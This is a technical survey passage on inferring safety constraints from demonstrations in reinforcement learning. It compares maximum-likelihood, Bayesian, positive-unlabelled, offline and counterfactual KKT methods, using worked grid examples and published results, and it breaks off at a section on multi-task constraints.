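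In their first test, an agent crossed a grid of 81 cells from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions and preferring short paths. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm selected feature, action and state constraints that matched true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was unsurprising. A robot that later had to travel from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would need to know about the ban from the start.

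Lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations both led to more false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour matched the demonstrations closely even though many of the inferred constraints were false, so a close fit is poor evidence that the constraints are right.

Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle and divided the floor into squares one foot across. The algorithm marked only part of the obstacle in the middle, along with three squares of clear floor. The marked part was enough to explain why people on that walk would avoid the rest. Someone using the map to plan a walk from another direction might step on an unmarked part. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle, but might also have marked more clear floor.

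The algorithm also depends on perfectly obedient demonstrators. If even one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on a square, the algorithm could never have forbidden it. The algorithm needs a finite table of states too, but *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) extends it to continuous systems by approximating them with a table. In tests on a pendulum with a two-dimensional state, constraints inferred from the table transferred well to the original system.

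### A fixed price for each forbidden cell

A grid of nine cells is small enough for the size penalty that Scobee and Sastry rejected as too slow. Let the learner choose the constraint $C$ with the highest score

$$\ln P(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_n\mid C)-\lambda\,|C|,$$

where $|C|$ is the number of forbidden cells and $\lambda$ is the price of each. If all $n$ demonstrations take the top route, forbidding a bottom cell as well as the centre doubles the probability of each demonstration. This adds $n\ln 2$ to the log-likelihood and costs $\lambda$, so it pays when $n\ln 2>\lambda$. With $\lambda=3$, the scores are:

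| Demonstrations | Nothing forbidden | Centre only | Centre and one bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **−2.91** | −3.69 | −6 |
| 2 | −5.82 | **−4.39** | −6 |
| 4 | −11.65 | **−5.77** | −6 |
| 5 | −14.56 | −6.47 | **−6** |

After one demonstration the learner forbids nothing, because the model allows for an expert that takes a longer route by chance. After two, three or four, it forbids only the centre. From the fifth onwards it also forbids a bottom cell, even though the fifth trip over the top was identical to the first four.

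Repeating the same demonstration enough times outweighs any fixed penalty. A larger penalty only delays this. With a penalty of 70, the learner would keep the bottom row open for 100 demonstrations, but it would need 32 demonstrations before it forbade the centre.

The KL threshold is equivalent to a penalty that grows with the number of demonstrations, because a threshold of $d$ requires a log-likelihood gain of $d$ per demonstration. On this grid, any threshold between 0.69 and 2.22 forbids only the centre, regardless of the number of demonstrations. It would leave the bottom row open even if 50 different people had all gone over the top, even though that would be good reason to suspect that something was wrong with the bottom. The right threshold also varies between environments. A threshold of 0.1 worked well on the 81-cell grid but is too low here.

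### Penalising a network for what it forbids

A neural network has no list of forbidden cells to count. Anwar and colleagues instead subtract a penalty of

$$\delta\,\big(1-\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

for each demonstration and each trajectory that the learner samples from its own policy, where $\zeta_\theta(\xi)$ is the feasibility that the network gives the trajectory. They set $\delta$ to 0.5 or 0.6. The aim is to push the network's outputs towards 1 except where the likelihood gives it a reason to forbid something. (The survey by Liu and colleagues prints this term with the opposite sign, which would reward the network for forbidding.)

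This penalty depends on how often the learner's policy enters the forbidden region, not on the region's size. When the learner stops using the bottom row, low feasibility there no longer adds to the penalty.

The grid shows how weak this makes the penalty. Suppose the centre is already forbidden, and the top and bottom routes have feasibilities of 1 and $f$. A maximum-entropy learner then takes the bottom route in $f/(1+f)$ of its runs. The likelihood pushes $f$ down with a strength of $1/(1+f)$. The penalty, averaged over the sampled runs, pushes $f$ up with a strength of $\delta f/(1+f)$, which is always smaller because $\delta$ is less than 1 and $f$ is at most 1. The penalty therefore slows the decline in $f$ but can't stop it. With $\delta=0.5$, it cancels half of the downward push when $f=1$ and only a twentieth when $f=0.1$.

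Anwar and colleagues did not report an experiment without the penalty. Their ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes, cover only the importance weights and early stopping. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty helped the constraints transfer from the Ant robot to other robots. They also set the weight of the entropy bonus to zero in these experiments, which may have helped because the bonus leads a learner to forbid unused routes.

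Liu and colleagues compared four methods in their benchmark, two of which (MECL and VICRL) included a term to keep the constraint small. Most of the constraints these two methods inferred on the 49-cell grids were still too large, and Liu and colleagues concluded that the term had a limited effect.

### A penalty is a prior belief

The price of a forbidden cell has a natural interpretation in Bayesian inference, which starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and multiplies it by the likelihood of the data to get a posterior probability. If each cell is independently forbidden with prior probability $q$, the most probable constraint is the one with the highest penalised score when

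$$\lambda=\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

A price of 3 corresponds to a prior probability of about 5%.

If the penalty is treated as a prior, evidence should eventually outweigh it, since enough evidence should overturn any moderate belief. The error is in the likelihood, which treats five trips by the same person as five independent coin tosses. A better model of the expert fixes this without changing the penalty. For example, allowing a one-in-ten chance that the expert has a fixed habit limits the evidence for a blocked bottom row to 20 to 1. The gain in log-likelihood then stays below $\ln 20 \approx 2.996$, so a penalty of 3 keeps the bottom row open for any number of demonstrations.

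A full Bayesian learner also keeps a probability for every candidate constraint instead of only the most probable one, so a planner can weigh the risk of crossing an untested cell against the extra length of a detour. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer such a posterior distribution in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method works with suboptimal demonstrations, fragments of trajectories and environments with randomness. They report that it produces more accurate constraints and safer policies than earlier methods. A hierarchical version saves computation by inferring constraints in separate parts of the environment and combining them.

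### Where the data are silent

A posterior probability can look like something the learner inferred from the demonstrations when it only repeats the prior. Suppose one learner starts with a 5% prior probability that each cell is forbidden, and another starts with 50%. Both then watch a very large number of trips over the top. The table gives each learner's final probability that the bottom-middle cell is forbidden.

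| Prior | Expert known to prefer the top out of habit | Expert known to choose at random between equally good routes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 57% |

Trips made out of habit are no evidence about the bottom row, so neither learner's beliefs change. If the expert chooses at random, both learners become certain that at least one of the three bottom cells is forbidden. But the demonstrations don't show which one, or whether there are several, so the learners divide the probability according to their priors and never agree.

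Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that a learner can still use the posterior for active learning, choosing what data to collect next. On the grid, the next demonstration to collect would be one that starts in the bottom-left cell. A single trip along the bottom row would show both learners that the row is open.

Examples of worse behaviour can also help. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked. The method can represent violations of different severity and does not need to compute a new policy at every iteration. If the person put trips along the bottom in a lower-ranked group than equally short trips over the top, the ranking would provide evidence against the bottom row that no number of good demonstrations could.

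### Priors about shape

Obstacles usually come in one piece, but a prior that treats cells as independent does not reflect this. A learner can correct for it by adding a penalty $\mu$ for every edge between a forbidden cell and an allowed one, on top of the penalty $\lambda$ per forbidden cell. The centre alone has four such edges. Adding the bottom-middle cell makes five, while adding either bottom corner makes six. If the demonstrations suggest that something on the bottom row is forbidden, this prior breaks the tie in favour of the bottom-middle cell.

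A prior that favours smooth or connected regions does not necessarily favour small ones. Forbidding the centre and the whole bottom row also leaves five edges, so if $\lambda$ were zero, this set would be no less probable under the prior than the centre and the bottom-middle cell. A learner that fills in the gaps between forbidden cells will correctly forbid the inside of a pit, but it will also wrongly forbid a gap between two pillars.

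Other learners restrict the form a constraint may take, which amounts to giving every other form a prior probability of zero. The dissertation *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning* does this for control problems by assuming affine constraints, whose boundaries are flat. In simulations, its method inferred less conservative constraints than a baseline, with comparable safety guarantees. Scobee and Sastry's features have a similar effect, because one feature can stand for a rule that covers many states. Such restrictions, like the boxes that Chou and colleagues fitted to obstacles, determine whether states that no expert went near are forbidden, but they can also rule out the true constraint. If the learner could forbid only whole rows or columns of the nine-cell grid, no constraint available to it would explain the detour, because the expert used cells in both the centre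 row and the centre column.

Variational methods, which replace an exact posterior with an approximation that is easier to compute, usually put the prior on each state-action pair separately. In VICRL, Liu and colleagues describe the feasibility $\phi$ of each pair by a Beta distribution, a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of evidence for and against. A network outputs the two parameters, and training maximises

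$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)\big]-\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal{D}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(\phi\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(\phi)\big],$$

where $q$ is the learned distribution, $p(\phi)$ is the prior and $\mathcal{D}$ is the data. The first term rewards a good fit and the second penalises departures from the prior. Liu and colleagues present this as an extension of the penalty on low feasibility, because it controls the spread of the distribution as well as its average.

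The sum covers only the state-action pairs in the data, so a prior under which most things are allowed acts mainly where the expert's behaviour has already shown that they are. The prior has no direct effect on a bottom row that the expert never entered, where the network's output depends on how it generalises from the cells it was trained on. An exact posterior would at least return to the prior there, so a user could see which belief the answer came from.

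### Asking for a level of confidence

The cautious feasibility value that Subramanian and colleagues use also comes from a Beta distribution. They explain the idea with a car changing lanes. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre $\xi$ safe. For a confidence level of 90%, the learner uses the value that the true fraction has a 90% probability of exceeding under its Beta distribution.

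A network compares the manoeuvre with each demonstration and outputs two numbers between 0 and 1, which count as partial evidence for and against the manoeuvre being feasible. If a single demonstration provides full evidence for feasibility and none against, the Beta distribution has a mean of 0.67, but the cautious value is only 0.32. The cautious value rises to 0.79 with nine such demonstrations and to 0.95 with 49. This is why more demonstrations can loosen the constraint.

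The learner tests whether a policy trained under the inferred constraint reaches a target reward, and if it doesn't, more demonstrations are needed. On the simulated Walker robot, higher targets required more demonstrations at 80% confidence. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 150, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both constraint violations and reward.

Subramanian and colleagues claim that the learned constraint will be strict enough with the chosen probability, but they do not prove this, and their training procedure does not guarantee it. They tested the claim by measuring how often the learned policy broke the true constraint. At 70% confidence, the violation rate was below 30% on four of five simulated robots but not on the Biased Pendulum, where every method performed poorly.

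The violation rate depends on where the policy goes as well as on how many dangerous spots the learned constraint misses. If the constraint misses just one spot on the policy's usual route, the policy may break the true constraint in every run. If it misses a hundred spots elsewhere, the policy may never break the true constraint, even though the learned one is still too loose. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that even a policy learned at a high confidence level may violate the true constraint.

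They define the uncertainty their method measures as the kind that comes from limited data. This covers sampling error, which shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but not the structural ambiguity that remains when every demonstration performs the same task. On the nine-cell grid, a learner that forbids the whole bottom row can still take the top route and earn as much as the expert. The demonstrations would therefore pass the check on reward as sufficient, although none of them shows whether the bottom row is safe.

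If the learner's own task were to cross the bottom row, the check would fail and the learner would request more demonstrations. If the user responded by recording more trips over the top, this could repeat indefinitely, because the check can show that the policy earns too little but not which demonstration is missing.

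## Using forgone reward as evidence that behaviour is forbidden

On the nine-cell grid, the expert goes over the top and visits neither the centre nor the bottom row. Only the centre offered a shorter route, so avoiding it suggests that it is forbidden. Maximum-likelihood training can forbid both the centre and the bottom row, and a penalty on the size of the forbidden set doesn't distinguish between them, because every forbidden cell adds the same amount.

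Several methods for training neural constraints label unvisited behaviour as forbidden only if it would have earned the expert more reward. Chou and colleagues first used this argument with an integer program. Behaviour that would have earned the same or less gets no label, so the network's output for that behaviour depends on how it generalises.

### Learning from safe and unlabelled examples

If a trajectory earns more than the expert's, at least one of its states must be forbidden, but most of them may be safe. Machine-learning researchers call data like this positive and unlabelled. Hospital records, for example, show which patients have been diagnosed with diabetes, but the remaining patients include both healthy people and people with undiagnosed diabetes. In constraint inference, the demonstrated states are the positive examples, because they are known to be safe, and the states on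 higher-reward trajectories are unlabelled.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from unlabelled ones and then correct its threshold. They assume that every safe state has the same probability $f$ of carrying a label, so that

$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid s) = f\cdot\Pr(\text{safe}\mid s).$$

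A state is then more likely safe than not if the classifier's output is above $0.5f$. Suppose there are 100 demonstrated states and 300 unlabelled ones, and 150 of the unlabelled ones are safe. Of the 250 safe states, 100 are labelled, so $f$ is 0.4. The classifier outputs about 0.4 throughout the safe region, and the usual threshold of 0.5 would forbid all of it. The corrected threshold of 0.2 permits it, while forbidden states score close to 0 because no demonstration includes them.

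The correction works only if the expert and the learner's policy visit safe states in similar proportions. Peng and Billard give the example of a robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but has to stay within a narrow strip. Inside the strip, the expert and the policy would behave much the same. But on the nine-cell grid, the expert goes over the top and the policy may go along the bottom. The bottom cells then have no labels, so the classifier forbids them even if they are safe.

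Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, acknowledge that this assumption can be unrealistic and drop it. Their second method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy to collect reward while obeying the current constraint network, and run it from the starting point of each demonstration.
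2. Keep only the trajectories that earn at least as much as the matching demonstration, plus a margin if the expert may not be optimal.
3. For each state on these trajectories, calculate the average distance to the nearest few demonstrated states. If it is greater than a threshold $d_r$, count the state as a likely violation.
4. Train the network to output 1 on demonstrated states and 0 on likely violations, and leave out the remaining states.

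The reward filter in the second step also keeps bad policies from distorting the learned constraint. To save time, the learner trains the policy only briefly in each round, so the policy may visit places where no sensible agent would go. Without the filter, the network would learn to forbid those places, and the next policy could be even worse.

The method also stores all the likely violations it finds and reuses them in later rounds. This prevents what Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. Once the policy learns to avoid the left side of an obstacle, it produces no more data there, and a network trained only on new data may gradually start to permit the left side again.

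In tests with simulated robots, the method was usually more accurate than MECL, the maximum-entropy method. Given 30 demonstrations that obeyed an unknown speed limit in each of three directions, it inferred a forbidden region whose overlap with the true one averaged 0.87, compared with 0.77 for MECL. The resulting policies broke the limits in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for MECL. In another test, Peng and Billard inferred a forbidden region around four cups, and the robot still avoided the cups when they reused that region with new starting points and goals.

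In a harder test, a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, with ten demonstrations to learn from. The learned policy entered the true forbidden region in only 0.5% of steps, and the learned constraint covered 94% of that region. But only 48% of the space the constraint ruled out was actually forbidden, so the constraint was about twice as large as it should have been. With a different kind of policy, the learned constraint covered 99.9% of the true region, but only 42% of the space it ruled out was actually forbidden.

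The third step probably contributes to this, because distance from the demonstrations is weak evidence of danger. Suppose someone walks round the end of a long garden wall to reach the other side. The direct route is shorter, so something on it must be forbidden. But nearly all of that route is lawn, much of it as far from the walker's path as the wall is. A rule based on distance marks the lawn as forbidden too, and the stored examples keep it marked in every later round. Chou and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one waypoint at a time where the dynamics allowed it.

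The threshold $d_r$ therefore serves much the same purpose as a size penalty in other methods. Peng and Billard describe it as the user's belief about how large the forbidden region is. With a threshold of zero, the method would forbid nearly everything that the expert didn't visit, at least on the trajectories that pass the filter. For a simulated robot with an 18-dimensional state, they chose the threshold by assuming that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visits are violations.

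With no margin, the printed version of the filter also keeps trajectories that earn exactly as much reward as the expert's. On the nine-cell grid, the filter would keep a trip along the bottom, and with a threshold of less than one cell's width, all three bottom cells would count as likely violations. Requiring strictly more reward would leave them unlabelled.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

Peng and Billard's policy has to try forbidden things before the network can learn to forbid them, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a real road. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, avoid this with ICSDICE, a method that learns from a fixed dataset of the expert's trajectories and other recorded behaviour, without acting in the environment.

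ICSDICE applies the forgone-reward argument to occupancy measures. In their survey, Liu and colleagues describe a "superior distribution" as the occupancy measure of any policy that earns more than the expert. Under a hard constraint, each superior distribution must include at least one forbidden state-action pair. The learner therefore looks for superior distributions and gives a positive cost to at least one pair in each, choosing only pairs that the expert's demonstrations don't cover. It also encourages sparsity, so that few pairs have a cost.

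To find these distributions without new data, the learner solves a problem of the form

$$\max_{\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r(s,a)]-\beta\,D_f(\rho\,\|\,\rho^{O}),$$

where $\rho$ must be an occupancy measure that the dynamics allow and that obeys the current constraint. The second term penalises differences from $\rho^{O}$, the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset. Without it, the learner might choose a distribution full of actions whose effects nobody had recorded.

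The dataset doesn't need to contain a complete trajectory that beats the expert's. On the nine-cell grid, one person might have stepped from the start into the centre and gone back, and another might have stepped from the bottom-middle cell into the centre and on to the goal. An occupancy measure can combine the first person's first step with the second person's last step to form the two-step route. But if nobody in the dataset entered the centre, the learner has no data to build that route from.

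This method can therefore infer a rule only if somebody has broken it or at least come close to breaking it. Records of such behaviour probably exist for ordinary driving, but it would be hard to justify collecting them for a surgical robot.

### Simulating alternatives with a learned model

Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement by simulating the violations. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), trains a neural network on the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and control input. It then takes 24-step stretches of the demonstrations and makes 64 altered versions of each by adding random noise to the expert's control inputs. The network predicts where each altered version would lead.

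An alteration that earns more over 24 steps isn't necessarily an improvement. A marathon runner who sprints the first kilometre gains time on it and loses more time later. CF-KKT therefore adds an estimate $\hat V$ of the reward still to come after the last step. Let $u_h$ and $x_h$ be the altered control inputs and the states they lead to, and let $\tilde u_h$ and $\tilde x_h$ be the expert's inputs and the states that the model predicts for them. The value-augmented advantage over $H$ steps is

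$$\hat A=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\big[r(x_h,u_h)-r(\tilde x_h,\tilde u_h)\big]+\gamma^H\big[\hat V(x_H)-\hat V(\tilde x_H)\big].$$

Both versions start from the same state and use the same model, so the difference comes from the altered inputs. CF-KKT keeps an altered version if $\hat A$ is positive and otherwise discards it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, every altered version with a positive advantage breaks the constraint at some point in the 24 steps. They suppose, for contradiction, that an altered version has a positive advantage but breaks no rule during those steps. If it ends in a state with no permitted way to continue, the value of that state is minus infinity by definition, so the advantage can't be positive. If there is a permitted way to continue, joining the best one to the altered steps gives a complete, permitted trajectory that earns more than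 the expert did from the same starting state. This is impossible because the expert's whole trajectory was the best permitted one, so the rest of it must also be the best permitted one from any state along the way.

This lemma requires an expert whose trajectory is the best of all permitted ones, the true dynamics, and the true value of the best permitted continuation. CF-KKT has only approximations to these:

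- **The expert.** Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe their demonstrations as only locally optimal, so the expert may have missed a better permitted route.
- **The dynamics.** The model learns only from the expert's steps but has to predict the effects of very different inputs. In the robot tasks, the noise has a standard deviation of 2, while inputs have to stay between −1 and 1. Even if the expert's input is 0, about 62% of the altered inputs end up at one of the two limits.
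- **The value.** $\hat V$ comes from the rewards that the expert went on to collect. None of the expert's states lacked a permitted continuation, so the estimate has no examples of such states to learn from.

Zhang and colleagues checked how much these approximations matter on five simulated robot tasks, using the true constraints only for the check. On three tasks, every altered version that CF-KKT kept contained a violation. On the other two, 95% and 92% did. Violations were common in these tasks anyway. On the Walker task, where the robot has to stay under a speed limit, 97% of the states in the versions that CF-KKT kept exceeded the limit, but so did 74% of the transitions in a benchmark dataset of suboptimal behaviour.

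The simulated stretches have to be long enough for a violation to develop. On the Hopper task, which limits the angle of a one-legged robot's foot, 8% of the versions broke the limit at the first step and 72% at the last. The final policy committed more violations on all five tasks when the stretches were 12 or 48 steps long instead of 24.

### What the two losses contribute

CF-KKT represents the constraint as a network $\hat c$ that should be positive on forbidden states and zero or negative elsewhere. It trains the network with two losses. The counterfactual loss is the average, over the altered versions that CF-KKT kept, of

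$$\max\Big\{m-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\hat c(x_h,u_h),\ 0\Big\}^2,$$

so it penalises any version on which the average of $\hat c$ is below a margin $m$, which is 1 or 2. The lemma guarantees only one violation in the 24 steps, but this loss raises $\hat c$ at all of them equally, including the starting state, which the expert visited. Zhang and colleagues use the average because it gives a smoother training signal and because most of the simulated states did turn out to be violations. On the Hopper task, however, a quarter of them were safe.

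The second loss uses only the expert's steps and relies on the KKT conditions for local optimality. It is the average of

$$\|\nabla\hat L\|^2+w_p\max\{\hat c,0\}^2+w_c(\tilde\lambda\,\hat c)^2+w_a|\hat c|.$$

The first term measures how far the expert's incentive to earn more reward is from balancing the constraint and the dynamics. The second penalises the network for forbidding something the expert did. The third enforces complementary slackness, so the constraint has an effect only at its limit.

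These conditions are looser than the exact KKT conditions, which link each time step to the next. Training with the exact conditions produced infinite or undefined losses on two tasks and poor rewards on the rest, so Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately. They also calculate the multiplier $\tilde\lambda$ from $\hat c$ with a fixed formula instead of solving for it.

The last term, $w_a|\hat c|$, is the activity regulariser. Without it, the network could give every expert step a large negative value, as if the expert had never come near a limit. The regulariser pulls these values towards zero, which amounts to assuming that the expert was always close to the limit. If a driver is content at 90 km/h, it favours a speed limit of about 90. In a test with a simplified pair of losses, removing the regulariser made the constraint more permissive on all five robot tasks. On the Hopper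 task, the share of transitions it permitted rose from 9% to 45%, almost exactly the true share, but on some other tasks the constraint remained far too strict.

The table shows the share of transitions in the benchmark dataset that each constraint permits. The last two columns give the average number of steps, out of 1,000, in which the final policy broke the true constraint.

| Robot and limit | Truly permitted | KKT loss alone | Both losses | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT |
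|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 68% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 89% | 53% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 24% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 39% | 36% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 20% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

With the counterfactual loss alone, the network permitted nothing on any of the tasks, because that loss never pushes $\hat c$ down. It still ranked states well, with a forbidden state scoring higher than a permitted one 78% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the KKT loss alone and 50% for guessing. The simulated alternatives therefore help locate the forbidden region, and the expert's own steps help set its extent.

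The constraint learned with both losses was closer to the true one overall, but it permitted too little on all five tasks. On the Hopper task, it permitted 24% of transitions when 45% were safe, so it rejected at least 47% of the safe ones. Adding the counterfactual loss, which is based on forgone reward, made the constraint stricter on every task. On four of them, the KKT loss alone had permitted too much, and the addition overcorrected. On HalfCheetah, the constraint was too strict even before the addition.

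Forbidding everything did not reliably make the robots safe either. The final policy trains only on the recorded transitions the constraint permits, so if the constraint permits none, the policy has nothing to learn from. With the counterfactual loss alone, HalfCheetah and Walker never broke their limits and earned almost no reward. But the Ant robot whose joint speeds were limited exceeded those limits in 163 steps out of 1,000, more than ten times as often as with both losses.

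### How CF-KKT compares with earlier methods

CF-KKT's policies broke the true constraint between 34.6% and 96.8% less often than ICSDICE's. Its constraint learner used only the 50,000 expert transitions in each task, while ICSDICE also used 200,000 suboptimal ones. CF-KKT earned more reward than ICSDICE on two tasks and less on the other three. Results varied a lot between the ten training runs. On HalfCheetah, where the improvement was smallest, CF-KKT averaged 54 violations with a standard deviation of 49, and ICSDICE averaged 83 with a standard deviation of 59.

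Every method still needed the suboptimal data for its final policy, which was trained on the transitions that the learned constraint allowed. CF-KKT can therefore infer a constraint without any recorded violations, but these five experiments don't show that the whole process works without them.

ICSDICE was also the best earlier method in the four simulated mazes, where its average overlap with the true forbidden region was 0.425, compared with 0.707 for CF-KKT. SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for the comparison, averaged 0.379. CF-KKT's advantage over ICSDICE was largest for a round obstacle, where CF-KKT scored 0.815 and ICSDICE scored 0.428. The comparison marked 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, which hides any difference in how much area the methods would forbid and limits their scores. If the true region covered 10% of a maze, even a perfect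 ranking would score only 0.67.

Planning routes through the mazes is a more practical test. The agent spent 4% to 9% of its time in the forbidden region when following routes planned with CF-KKT's constraints, against 14% to 21% with ICSDICE's. Even with the true constraint, it spent up to 6% of its time there, because the controller cut corners while following the planned route.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler problem in which only one number in the constraint is unknown. Using a single demonstration, they learned the dynamics and then solved a KKT program like the one Chou and colleagues used.

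| Robot | True value | KKT program | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer (squared radius of obstacle) | 0.04 | 0.0484 | – |
| Quadcopter (squared radius of obstacle) | 64 | 64 | – |
| HalfCheetah (furthest position back) | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| BlockedAnt (furthest position back) | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

The BlockedAnt result would keep the robot out of almost a full unit of safe ground, while the ICSDICE result would let it go about one unit too far. Zhang and colleagues connect their error to the demonstration, which satisfied the KKT conditions less closely than the others did. The program requires the demonstration to obey the inferred limit of −2.05, so the robot can't have gone further back than that. It stopped well short of where it was allowed to go, and the program treated its stopping point as the limit.

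Errors in the reward can have a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the exact reward formula with a network trained to predict reward values, violations on HalfCheetah rose from 54 to 134 per 1,000 steps. A network can predict the reward accurately at each point and still be wrong about its slope, which the KKT conditions depend on. Training the network to match the slope as well brought violations down to 51, but this required the formula that the network was meant to replace.

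### When the expert misses an opportunity

All of these methods treat forgone reward as evidence that behaviour is forbidden. If the expert on the nine-cell grid takes the top route because nobody told them that the centre was open, a learner that assumes the expert took the best permitted route will forbid the centre. Further demonstrations by the same person won't correct the mistake.

As long as the expert obeys the true constraint, this kind of error can only make the inferred constraint too wide. Everything the expert did is permitted, but some of the higher-reward actions the expert didn't take may be permitted too. Poor demonstrations therefore add to the over-conservatism that forgone reward was supposed to reduce.

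The maze experiments may contain some of this error. Zhang and colleagues generated the expert's routes with a shortest-path algorithm and had a standard controller follow them. The reward in these mazes depends on the distance to the goal at every time step, so covering the same route faster would earn more reward. If the controller was slower than necessary, CF-KKT could have wrongly labelled safe, faster driving as a violation.

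A simple precaution is to require a larger improvement before counting a trajectory as unsafe. But a learner that ignores improvements of less than 10% can't learn about an obstacle that made the expert's route only 5% longer.

Chou and colleagues use graded labels so that they don't have to discard all the small improvements. They recorded people steering a simulated car around a box and between some trees. If a demonstration had cost $c$, they treated any trajectory that cost less than $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. For a cost $c'$ between $0.9c$ and $c$, they set the probability that the trajectory was unsafe to

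$$1-\frac{c'-0.9c}{0.1c}.$$

If a person trying to minimise distance drove 20 m, a 17 m alternative would be unsafe with probability 1, a 19 m alternative would be unsafe with probability 0.5, and a 20 m alternative would give no evidence. Each grid cell then gets a probability of being forbidden. The probabilities of the cells on a trajectory must add up to at least the probability that the trajectory is unsafe, and a smoothness penalty favours similar values in neighbouring cells.

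This experiment had the highest error in the paper, which Chou and colleagues expected because some of the labels were likely to be wrong. The 10% band is also only a guess about the drivers. If someone drove 20 m when the best permitted route was 17 m, a permitted route of 17.5 m would count as certainly unsafe.

Peng and Billard allow for imperfect experts with a margin $\delta$ in their filter, which keeps a trajectory if $(1-\delta)$ times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward. This margin makes the test stricter only when rewards are positive. In their task with the tall cylinders, the reward was minus the path length and $\delta$ was 0.03. As printed, the filter would keep paths up to about 3% longer than the expert's, and the method would use them as possible evidence of violations. If the code follows the printed formula, this may be another reason why so much of the space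 the method forbade was safe.

### Limiting the value of unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros rely less on the assumption that the expert is optimal. Their method, SafeQIL, learns a policy without reconstructing the constraint, and it limits the value it assigns to unfamiliar states.

A network called a discriminator estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. SafeQIL then mixes the task reward with a penalty for unfamiliarity:

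$$\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-\phi(s))\ln\phi(s).$$

If the task reward is 1, a state with $\phi=0.9$ gives 0.89, while a state with $\phi=0.1$ gives −1.97. An agent in an unfamiliar state can therefore do better by returning to familiar ones. Methods that multiply the feasibilities of all the steps give it less reason to return, because one step with low feasibility can make the whole trajectory count as unsafe.

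SafeQIL also compares each unfamiliar state with the most similar demonstrated state. If the unfamiliar state has a higher expected total reward, training lowers that estimate towards the demonstrated state's. For example, if a shortcut's estimate is 20 and the nearest demonstrated state's is 12, the shortcut's should end up no higher than 12. CF-KKT would treat the extra 8 as evidence that the shortcut was forbidden, whereas SafeQIL only lowers the estimate, which removes most of the agent's reason to try the shortcut.

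Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on the same four tasks and 40 human demonstrations per task that they used for VICRL. Each entry in the table gives the average reward, then the safety cost. The unconstrained learner is SAC, the algorithm SafeQIL builds on.

| Task | Human | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4; 0 | 27.5; 49 | 21.9; 63 | 5.3; 34 |
| Circle within a boundary | 24.3; 0 | 58.8; 392 | 26.3; 5 | 27.1; 29 |
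| Press buttons with a car | 14.1; 0 | 19.5; 299 | −14.1; 35 | −3.8; 70 |
| Push an object with a car | 7.5; 0 | 1.5; 245 | −9.1; 56 | −0.6; 57 |

SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than the unconstrained learner on every task, and on the two car tasks it lost less reward than VICRL. Its safety cost was still far above the human's, which was zero, and its reward on both car tasks was negative. On the goal task, removing the limit on unfamiliar states lowered the average safety cost slightly, from 34 to 29, but made the results vary much more between the three training runs.

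The human scores also show that forgone reward would be hard to use on these tasks. When pushing an object, the human earned more than the unconstrained learner, so a learner of that quality would seldom improve on the demonstrations and would provide little evidence about the constraint. On the goal task, the unconstrained learner earned 27.5 and the human 11.4. The human gave up some of that difference to avoid hazards and may have lost some by steering with a keyboard, but a method based on forgone reward would attribute all of it to the constraint. Recording the same person on the same course without the hazards would give an estimate of how much was due to the keyboard.

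## Demonstrations of several tasks under one shared constraint

When a demonstration leaves part of a constraint undecided, repeating the same task rarely helps, because the expert still has no reason to go near the undecided states. A different task may give the expert a reason. A household robot must not break plates whether it is making toast or clearing the table, so demonstrations of both tasks contain evidence about the same constraint. In 2018, Chou and colleagues posed the problem of learning one constraint shared by several tasks. In the work below, unless stated otherwise, the reward differs between tasks while the dynamics and the constraint stay the same.

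### A second task on the grid

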